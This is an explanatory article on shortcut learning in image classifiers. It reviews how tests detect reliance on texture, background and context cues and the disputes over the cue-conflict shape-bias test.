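# Texture, background and context shortcuts in computer vision models

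## What a visual shortcut is and how a test detects one

Image classification means giving a picture a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers collect labelled photographs and adjust a model, nearly always a neural network, until its answers match the labels, rather than writing the rules by hand. Standard training, known in research papers as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to minimise its average error on the training photographs. The usual collection is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and a separate test set.

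Research on visual shortcuts deals mainly with four kinds of model. A convolutional network (CNN) computes its answer by applying filters to small patches of the image. A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. A CLIP-type model learns by matching images with their captions and classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. A generative vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, takes an image and a question and answers in words.

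A vision model can predict the right label in a way that nobody intended. A cue is any property of an image that a model could use to predict the label, such as the object's shape, its texture, the background or a watermark. A core feature is a property of the object itself that makes the label correct. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails under conditions where the model is meant to work.

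### Why training rewards a shortcut

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the standard illustration as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can keep its training error low by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then misclassifies a cow at the beach.

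A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and 95% of them show the animal on its usual ground. One rule classifies each photograph by the ground alone. Another uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time on any ground. It makes errors because animals vary in pose, distance and lighting. The photographs fall into four groups, each containing all the images with the same label and the same value of the cue, which here is the ground.

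| | Photographs | Ground rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Average over the 1,000 photographs | | 95% | 90% |
| Average over a test with equal groups | | 50% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 90% |

Standard training compares 95% with 90% and favours the ground. Letting the model consult both cues does not help much. The two rules disagree on 140 photographs, and the ground is right on 95 of those, so a model that must pick one rule for all disagreements still does best by following the ground. (A real network also has degrees of confidence to work with, and can do somewhat better than this.)

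An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, because developers usually make one by setting aside a random part of the same collection. It therefore has the same 95-to-5 mixture, and the ground rule scores 95% again. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. New pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. When the shapes changed places, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

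The usual way to measure this problem is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It can be far lower than average accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. After standard training, a network had 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% in its worst group. The same network classified every training photograph correctly, because real networks, unlike the simple rule based on the ground, can memorise the rare exceptions. Inspecting its training errors would therefore not have revealed the weakness.

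Some models cannot use a shortcut that is present in the data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, name three factors that determine how serious a problem a correlation causes: how often the cue and the label occur together, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how hard the intended task is. A model that receives only greyscale images cannot use colour, however well colour predicts the label. In Geirhos's stars and moons example, a fully connected network learned to classify by position, but the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this.

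### When a correlation counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. This definition fits image models badly, because a non-causal correlation can still be reliable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but one predicts the other well enough to be useful.

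Machine learning researchers mostly judge correlations by criteria other than causation. Bell and Wang read 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on it. The most common objection to a correlation, made in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. Papers also objected that the cue is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that using it does harm (80), or that a person would not use it (53). Some papers gave several reasons.

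The first of these is the most workable for testing. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. For a model, this means a link between a cue and a label that holds in the collected data but not in general. But Bell and Wang complain that papers rarely specify the conditions to which a model should generalise, and they point out that no correlation survives every conceivable change of conditions. The claim that a model uses a shortcut is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the conditions in which the model will be used.

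Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the model is used for. Many of ImageNet's photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding up the catch. The angler's hands are, and will remain, decent evidence for a program that sorts fishing-trip albums, but they are a shortcut for one that identifies fish on a market stall. Both programs could use the same model and photographs.

Breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that takes account of sex may predict it better. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, warn that removing such information can lower clinical performance. But relying on sex can also increase errors on men who have the disease, and defining a shortcut doesn't settle how to weigh the average benefit against the harm to a rare group. People also use context and, as Geirhos and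 colleagues note, recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but they cope far better than models when those surroundings are missing.

### Four test designs and their controls

A test for reliance on a cue changes the cue, leaves the object alone, and records whether the model's answer changes. Wang and Lu (2026) observe in *Inference Dynamics* that a cue can contribute a good deal to a decision without being enough to change it, so it helps to record the model's numerical score for the label as well.

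The trouble is that an edit never changes only the cue. It leaves cut edges, grey boxes or a slightly synthetic look, and a model may stumble over those. Each design therefore needs a control edit that leaves the same traces without giving the misleading information. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build this into their measure for generative vision-language models:

reliance = error after the misleading edit − error after the control edit

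To measure a model's reliance on text, for instance, researchers paste onto a photograph a sentence saying that a visible object is absent. As a control, they paste a sentence that agrees with the picture.

A cue-conflict image combines cues from two classes, such as the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, and the model's answer shows which cue prevails. The test only compares the two cues when they conflict, so a model that answers "elephant" may still recognise cats by shape when nothing contradicts the shape. Researchers also need to count the answers that match neither cue, because a preference calculated from only a few remaining images is weak evidence. As a control, they can use the same process to make images in which both cues come from one class. If the model fails on those too, the process has damaged the images.

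A suppression test weakens one cue, for example by blurring away fine texture, and measures how much accuracy drops. If the control has ruled out general damage, a large drop means that the model needed the cue on these images. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the cue but had another to fall back on.

Masking part of an image is an especially unreliable way to suppress a cue, because the mask itself can change the prediction. In the experiments of *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), convolutional networks misclassified images when a small portion was masked, whichever portion it was, and appeared to base their predictions on the pattern of the mask. In the medical images of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant regions pushed predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still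 visible. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, blacked out a handwritten 0 or 1 and warned that the model might treat the blank as evidence for 1, which has fewer white pixels. A sensible control masks an equal area elsewhere, or weakens a different cue by a comparable amount.

Instead of removing the background, a tester can swap it for one from another class. The picture stays complete, and the result shows how much accuracy depends on the background matching the object's class. As a control, the tester swaps in a different background from the same class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that a common ImageNet network lost 19.9 percentage points of accuracy when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds and 13.9 when they were pasted onto backgrounds of the correct class.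 The difference, 6.0 points, is the background gap. Without the control, the estimate would have been more than three times as high.

*Adding a cue to clean images.* The fourth design adds a suspected cue to images where it does not belong and checks whether the model's answers move towards the label that the cue is supposed to favour. If they do, adding the cue is enough to influence the model. The test does not show how often this matters in ordinary use, which depends on how often the cue appears. *Spawrious* (2023) counts a cue as harmful only if it triggers a label by itself, without the labelled object in the image.

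When a test adds a suspected shortcut to an image, a fall in overall accuracy is weak evidence that the model relies on it, because the addition may simply cover the object. Which class the errors favor is stronger evidence. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) overlaid a watermark on ImageNet's test photographs. One network's accuracy on the class "carton" rose by 40 points while its accuracy over all classes fell, and covering the objects cannot explain that rise. A different mark of equal size and contrast makes a good control.

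The share of a raw effect that comes from the editing itself varies a lot. Mohammad and Younis found that, on two models, placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as far as erasing the object did. As a control, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) ran 500 images through the same AI image editor it used to remove objects, with an instruction to preserve the content. This shifted Qwen3.5-9B's answer probabilities by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing an object shifted them by a further 0.061, so editing alone accounted for over a third of the raw shift.

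Subtracting the score in one matched condition from the score in another seems to work reasonably well even when editing makes the images harder. On the counting benchmark *DecoyCount* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1% and 61.8% in two matched conditions on edited images, compared with 41.6% and 66.3% on unedited public-domain images. The difference was 24.7 points in both sets, but only 14.4 points on photographs commissioned for the benchmark. The three sets also differ in content, so the agreement between the first two is encouraging but not conclusive.

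### Information in the model and information the model uses

Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict some property, such as the type of background, from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this does not show that the network's later steps use the information.

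A network can encode the core feature without relying on it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird stood on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test but reached 94% on plain grey backgrounds, so the network had information about the birds that the background overrode. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared a network after standard training with one trained specifically to protect the worst group. Their worst-group accuracies were 68.8% and 90.6%. After the researchers refitted only the final layer of each on data where background and bird type were unrelated, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%. The core feature was about equally decodable from both networks, but only the one trained to protect the worst group had been using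 it properly before the refit.

Conversely, a model can contain a cue and barely use it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could read a patient's sex from the models' internal activity with a score of 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the linear trace of sex lowered the score for detecting disease by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease score by 0.018, the most of any attribute. A more flexible probe could still recover sex afterwards, so the removal was incomplete. Removing five of the attributes with a nonlinear method put them in the same order, which makes the ranking more believable than the exact sizes of the drops.

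Brown and colleagues show, perhaps most clearly, why a probe should not be treated as a test for shortcuts. They compared chest X-ray models from which a probe could predict patients' age equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data had balanced ages, but by 47% per decade when age and disease were correlated in the training data.

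Finding where a cue is represented inside a network is not enough to show how to remove its influence. Wang and Lu replaced the internal activity at a cue's original location with activity from a matching image that lacked the cue. This largely undid the cue's effect on the answer in early layers but not in later ones, even though the cue was still influencing the decision there.

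## Testing whether a model goes by texture or by shape

The usual test of whether a model goes by texture or by shape comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used cue-conflict images to find out which matters more. Researchers had long explained convolutional networks as shape detectors, in which early filters find edges, later ones assemble the edges into wheels and windows, and the last ones recognise a car. This explanation didn't fit well with findings that networks could still classify photographs after the objects' shapes had been scrambled, and that they did poorly on sketches.

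Texture here means a pattern that looks statistically the same throughout a region, such as fur or many bottles together, but not one bottle on its own. Shape means the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs correctly from texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues cite one that could use only patches 9 pixels square from images 224 pixels wide. A patch that size can show a bit of fur but not the outline of a cat. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 70.0% of test photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network without that restriction.

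### Building and scoring the images

The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes. Five classes are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and the other six are household objects: chair, clock, oven, knife, bottle and keyboard.
2. They collected 48 texture images, three per class. For animals these were mostly patches of skin or fur, and for manufactured objects many copies of the object side by side.
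3. They ran all 208 images through four ImageNet networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and replaced any image that one of the four got wrong. If a network cannot recognise a texture by itself, its failure to report that texture in a mixed image tells us nothing.
4. They merged object photographs with texture images, making five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. That gives 1,280 images. In 80 of them both cues come from the same class, so there is no conflict, and the analysis leaves them out.

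Style transfer merges the two pictures by repainting the object photograph in the style of the texture image. A program passes both pictures through a trained network. It records which filters respond to the object photograph and where. For the texture image, it records only which filters tend to respond together, regardless of where. It then gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image until that image has the layout of the object and the filter combinations of the texture. The result might have a cat's outline and face with an elephant's wrinkled grey skin.

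Most of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are narrower than the 16 classes. The researchers translated them with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". They then calculated the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape, and N_texture is the number that match the texture. Suppose a network classifies 1,200 images and matches the shape on 180, the texture on 540 and neither on 480. Its shape bias is 180 / 720, or 25%. The calculation leaves out the 480 answers that match neither, such as "boat" for the cat in elephant skin. A second network with 15 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 1,140 that match neither would also score 25%, but on far weaker evidence. This matters in practice because Geirhos and colleagues observed that both people and networks found a substantial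 fraction of the images hard to recognise.

### How people and networks answered

Ninety-seven people took part in the study's nine experiments, each in only one, and ten of them did the main cue-conflict test. In each trial they saw a fixation square for 300 milliseconds and then the image for 300 milliseconds (the paper's appendix gives 200). A noise pattern followed for 200 milliseconds, to limit further processing in the brain and so make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. The observers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters favoured neither cue in their instructions and told the observers that there was no right or wrong answer.

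When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture, with a shape bias (the same percentage) of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat in elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan. Only ten people took part, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter much. The researchers told another ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, and this group still showed a substantial shape bias.

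Geirhos and colleagues also ran a simpler test, removing the texture to see whether the networks still recognised the object. Networks and people recognised greyscale versions of the 160 objects about as well as the colour originals. When the objects were filled in as black silhouettes, the networks' accuracy fell well below that of people, and the gap was wider still with line drawings of the edges. The researchers did not treat this as decisive, because networks trained on photographs cope badly with any large change in image statistics. They may fail on a line drawing because it is unfamiliar, whether or not they need texture. Style transfer was meant to avoid this problem by keeping the statistics closer to those of natural images, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that many of the resulting images show one of the cues too poorly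 to recognise.

Besides the four networks, deeper, wider and more compact ImageNet networks also preferred texture, as did a network trained on a different dataset, Open Images. The convolutional design does not make this preference inevitable, since a ResNet-50 trained on images with misleading textures relied mostly on shape.

### Evidence from cut-outs and rendered objects

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, created images with conflicting shapes and textures without using style transfer. They filled 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, with the surfaces of other things. One image, for example, showed a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19 classified the images using all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Its top label matched the shape in five images, the texture in four, and neither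 in the other 31.

Baker and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that the network gave to the two labels. The texture label was more probable for 23 images and the shape label for 17, a split that could easily arise by chance. There is much stronger evidence for a difference between kinds of object, which an average over all classes can hide. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

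The same study also tested images without the usual texture. VGG-19's first choice was wrong for all 20 photographs of glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings. It did better on plain black silhouettes, with the right label among its top five for 20 of 40, but this fell to seven for white figures on black and nine for red figures on white. The shapes had not changed, so these results support the concern about unfamiliar images.

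Baker and colleagues' most telling experiment tested overall form and local contour separately. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept most of the local curves. The network still ranked the right label in its top five for five of the six. Ten students who saw each picture for a second recognised only 23% of the scrambled objects, against 97% of intact ones. When the researchers instead gave the original silhouettes saw-toothed edges, the network failed to recognise them and people had no difficulty. Six images are very few, but the two results together are hard to explain unless the network relied on local pieces of contour, such as the curve of a handle, and hardly at all on how the pieces fit together.

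Cut-out silhouettes also lose the shading that shows an object's depth. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested whether this matters, using 100 3D models of objects in ten classes. They rendered each object from 12 angles and covered every view with each of 100 textures, for 120,000 combinations. They made two versions of each image, one with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on one another, and one with only the outline.

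ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the outlines and 69% with shading, compared with 22% on the style-transfer images. The average over five networks was 56% on the outlines and 70% with shading. Only one of the five, the Swin transformer, preferred texture, and only on the outlines. Geirhos and colleagues had likewise found a weaker texture preference when they filled silhouettes with texture as a control. Style transfer also spreads the texture across the background, while a cut-out has a clean edge against a plain background, which probably makes its shape easier to pick up. How strongly convolutional networks prefer texture, and sometimes whether they prefer it at all, therefore depends on how the test images were made.

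The gap between networks and people remains when the images are changed. Cutler and colleagues asked 125 students to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another. The students named 87% of shapes correctly from outlines and 92% with shading. From outlines, an average of 35% of the networks' answers matched the shape and 27% matched the texture. Even if the texture answers had counted as correct, the networks would have scored 62%, below the students' 87%.

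Shading also helped people and networks differently. It raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% on objects seen from unusual angles but made no significant difference on familiar views. The networks gained more on familiar views (12 points) than on unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern.

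The networks' weakness comes partly from how they weigh the cues. The researchers retrained only the final layer of a vision transformer, which favored shape the most of the five networks, to name shapes. Its accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to more than 95%. The training and test images showed the same 100 object models, so the result may not carry over to new objects, but the earlier layers evidently supplied enough information to identify these shapes.

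### Scores of later models

Most networks have a shape bias of 20% to 30% on the style-transfer images, according to *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), but several later kinds of model score far higher. They include image generators turned into classifiers (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, 2023) and generative vision-language models (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). They also include networks trained on images that start blurred, faint and low in colour and gradually become clear, as an infant's vision does (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025).

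| Model | Reported | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2018 | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 2023 | 42% | Jaini and colleagues |
| ViT-22B, a much larger one | 2023 | 87% | *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* |
| CLIP, labels in 80 wordings | 2023 | 57% | Jaini and colleagues |
| CLIP, labels in one wording | 2023 | 80% | Jaini and colleagues |
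| Parti, image generator | 2023 | 92% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion, image generator | 2023 | 93% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Imagen, image generator | 2023 | 99% | Jaini and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | 2024 | 48% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 2024 | 64% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 2024 | 68% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with infant-like training | 2025 | 90% | Lu and colleagues |
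| People | 2018 | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |

The transformer design may not explain the rise from 22% to 87%, because ViT-22B also learned from about 4 billion images, against ImageNet's 1.3 million. Cutler and colleagues' results with rendered objects are another reason for caution, since transformers were both the least and the most texture-inclined of their five networks. The least texture-inclined had seen around 300 times as many images as Swin, the most texture-inclined. It also lets distant patches exchange information directly, while Swin restricts the exchange to a local window, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of design from that of data.

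The two CLIP rows are the same model, and changing only the wording of the written labels moved its score by 23 points. The single wording gave more shape answers but lower accuracy over 17 sets of altered images, at 55% compared with 71% for the 80 wordings together. A 23-point difference in score between models in separate papers may therefore mean very little.

Imagen and Stable Diffusion normally produce pictures from text. To classify with them, Jaini and colleagues add random noise to the test image, have the generator reconstruct it once for each class from a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog", and choose the class whose reconstruction is closest to the test image. They suspect that this process favours shape because the generator has to rely on coarse structure, and an experiment with ResNet-50 supports this idea. Training ResNet-50 on noisy images raised its shape bias from 21%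 to 57%. Adding noise at test time as well raised it to 78%, but accuracy on the altered images then fell from 56% to 43%. Parti had a shape bias of 92% and works without noise, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that generative models rely much more on shape than ordinary convolutional networks do, with large differences between object classes. One purely generative model in the study gave erratic answers because its classification layer was untrained.

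Gavrikov and colleagues showed each vision-language model the cue-conflict images with a lettered list of the 16 classes and asked which option fitted best. Most models chose shape more often than texture, and most had a higher shape bias than the roughly 60% measured for CLIP, which many of them use as their image-processing part. The researchers also compared 11 models directly with their own image-processing parts. Only four differed significantly in shape bias, two upwards and two downwards, so it is unclear whether adding a language model shifts decisions towards shape, as the comparison with CLIP seems to suggest.

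The prompt matters more. By searching for effective prompts, Gavrikov and colleagues moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. They searched on the test images themselves, so the result shows that such prompts exist but doesn't estimate what a user would achieve. People can be steered somewhat too. When Geirhos and colleagues told observers to ignore shape, the observers' shape bias dropped to about 70%. GPT-4V's low score is also uncertain, because the model refused to answer about a tenth of the questions and the formula ignores refusals.

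GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 are several generations behind the models of late 2026, and their scores don't indicate how GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 would perform. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) built a new cue-conflict set from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and again found that standard classifiers relied mainly on texture. Networks trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape.

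Lu and colleagues say their networks rely on shape more than any reported before, although Imagen's 99% was higher. Their results on a different test, IllusionBench, are more interesting. In its images, the elements of a scene are arranged to form a larger shape. Their infant-like ResNet-50 identified 36% of the shapes, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15% for GPT-4o, even though the prompts told those two models to look for a shape. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images, one of the most shape-biased networks by the usual formula, identified 14%. This fits Baker and colleagues' finding, from scrambled silhouettes, that a network can prefer shape to texture and still be poor at recognizing how the parts of a shape fit together.

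## Disputes over the texture test and alternatives to it

Critics of Geirhos and colleagues' style-transfer test object to both its images and its scoring. Changing the test to address these objections alters the same network's score a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

### Texture in the background

Style transfer repaints the background as well as the object, so the texture covers much more of the image than the object does. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether this matters by painting the background white. They kept the original scoring and used an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last three columns below are calculated from the shape bias and the share of images on which the network's answer matched either the shape or the texture.

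| Images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| White background | 66% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at half size | 88% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

The white background raised the share of shape answers from 21% to 66% without any change to the network, so this objection is serious. But the white background also gives the object a crisp outline, so neither figure is the network's real shape bias.

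Wolff and Wolff think networks rely on whichever cue takes up more of the image. They trained small convolutional networks on artificial pictures in which two features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, identified each class. When the features conflicted, the networks tended to classify by the one with more pixels, whether it was a colour, a shape or a texture.

Networks still favoured texture on Geirhos and colleagues' filled silhouettes, which have no background texture either. Wolff and Wolff suggest this is because silhouettes lose the contours inside the object, while style transfer keeps them. That may be part of the reason, but ResNet-50 favoured shape on Cutler and colleagues' rendered outlines, which also lack those contours.

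Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background in six steps and used a scoring method from research on children. They gave each network an image, a second one with the same shape and a third with the same texture, and checked which of the two it represented as more similar to the first. Every trial counts because every answer matches either shape or texture. All the models moved towards shape as the background faded. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet went from 2% shape choices to slightly over half, while vision transformers reached 70% to 80%.

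An untrained ResNet-50 also strongly preferred shape in this test. It can't have recognised anything, so some of the preference must come from simple overlap between the images, because each "same shape" pair used the same source photograph. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, the preference for shape remained but varied more between models. Even then, the test measures whether a network matches two copies of one outline, which is easier than recognising a new cat as a cat.

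In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models and found that removing the background texture from the test substantially increased shape bias across them. The increase was about as large as the one from training a network on style-transferred images.

### What the texture images contain

The bottle texture in the original test shows many bottles, each with its own outline. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that such images contain colour and local shape as well as texture. If a network answers "bottle" because it has detected one small bottle, the test counts that as a texture answer.

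Kim and colleagues found some support for this. They compared how well models recognised each class in the mixed images with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and from edge drawings. Classes whose shapes were easy to recognise in the mixed images also tended to be easy in the edge drawings, but not in the silhouettes, so style transfer seems to preserve bits of contour better than overall form. Models also tended to do better on the pure shapes of classes whose textures they recognised well, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information. These correlations are weak evidence because they cover only 16 classes.

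The same researchers asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original images. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. A network can therefore base its answer mainly on a texture that many people cannot identify. This probably explains part of the gap between people and networks in the original test, because a person who can't name the texture can only report the shape.

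Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the answer buttons in the original study nudged undecided observers towards shape, because people answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the 16 classes. Geirhos and colleagues told some observers to name the texture, and these people still leaned towards shape and were slower than the main group (a median of 942 milliseconds, against 828). But they used the same silhouettes, so their results can't show whether the buttons had an effect. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their own study, but their images had no conflicting cues. The objection is reasonable but unproven, and measuring the effect of the buttons would require repeating the original test with written class names.

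### What the percentage leaves out

Kim and colleagues point out that the shape-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, so a model that reports the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores the same as one that reports them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise while a network gets worse at recognising shapes. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects from half size to a quarter, the shape bias rose by a point while shape answers fell from 50% to 38% of images.

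The original scoring also ignores every label outside the 16 classes. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image with a cat's shape. "Rabbit" is not among the 16, so the test records "cat" as a correct shape answer. Kim and colleagues rescored the images with all of ImageNet's labels allowed. The shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 fell only slightly, from 22% to 18%. It rose from 74% to 90% for a ResNet-50 that had undergone strong adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it.

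Restricting networks to 16 categories is needed for a fair comparison with the people in the experiment, who could choose only among 16 buttons. But the restricted test doesn't measure how a network behaves in ordinary use, when all its labels are available.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that a conflict between cues reveals only which one is more conspicuous, and that reliance is better measured by taking a cue away. They ran a suppression test on 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of the same 16 classes, with four manipulations:

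- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. Fine variation fades and strong edges remain.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

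Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and could also answer "not clear". The figures show accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
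| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed and almost three quarters when images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training made ResNet-50 less vulnerable to shuffling, but two other convolutional networks, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle.

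The gap between people and the better networks is partly due to scoring. A network's answer counted only if the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5, a threshold that was not applied to people. When the researchers took the most probable class instead, ConvNeXtV2's score on the 6-by-6 shuffle rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people. The basic ResNet-50's score rose only to 36%.

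The photographs were also easy to classify. Most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and such images may well contain several cues, any one of which is enough to identify the object. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after texture smoothing and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Texture thus mattered more on this harder task, although the shuffle still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the classes.

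### Whether shuffling and smoothing are equally strong

Comparing 28% with 80% makes sense only if the two manipulations remove similar amounts of the cues they target. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 images. Their texture score combines the variation within small windows with the amount of fine detail, and their shape score compares the edges before and after the manipulation. The table shows how much of each score remained.

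| Manipulation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| 6-by-6 shuffle | 100% | 18% |
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Box blur | 19% | 36% |

By these measures, the shuffle removed over four fifths of the shape, while the bilateral filter removed only about half of the texture. A box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of its surroundings, removes about as much texture as the shuffle removes shape, but it also destroys most of the shape. None of the filters tested allows a fair comparison with the shuffle, so the experiment does not establish that ResNet-50 depends on local shape more than texture.

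Shuffling also creates new edges where unrelated pieces meet. The texture score cannot reflect them because the formula caps it at 100%. The experiment also has no control that adds similar seams while keeping the object intact. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffled blocks may disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to shape. They also note that some modern training methods damage images in similar ways, such as by blanking out squares. A network trained on damaged images may perform better on shuffled ones for that reason alone, so the rise from 28% to 62% need not mean that it relies less on local shape.

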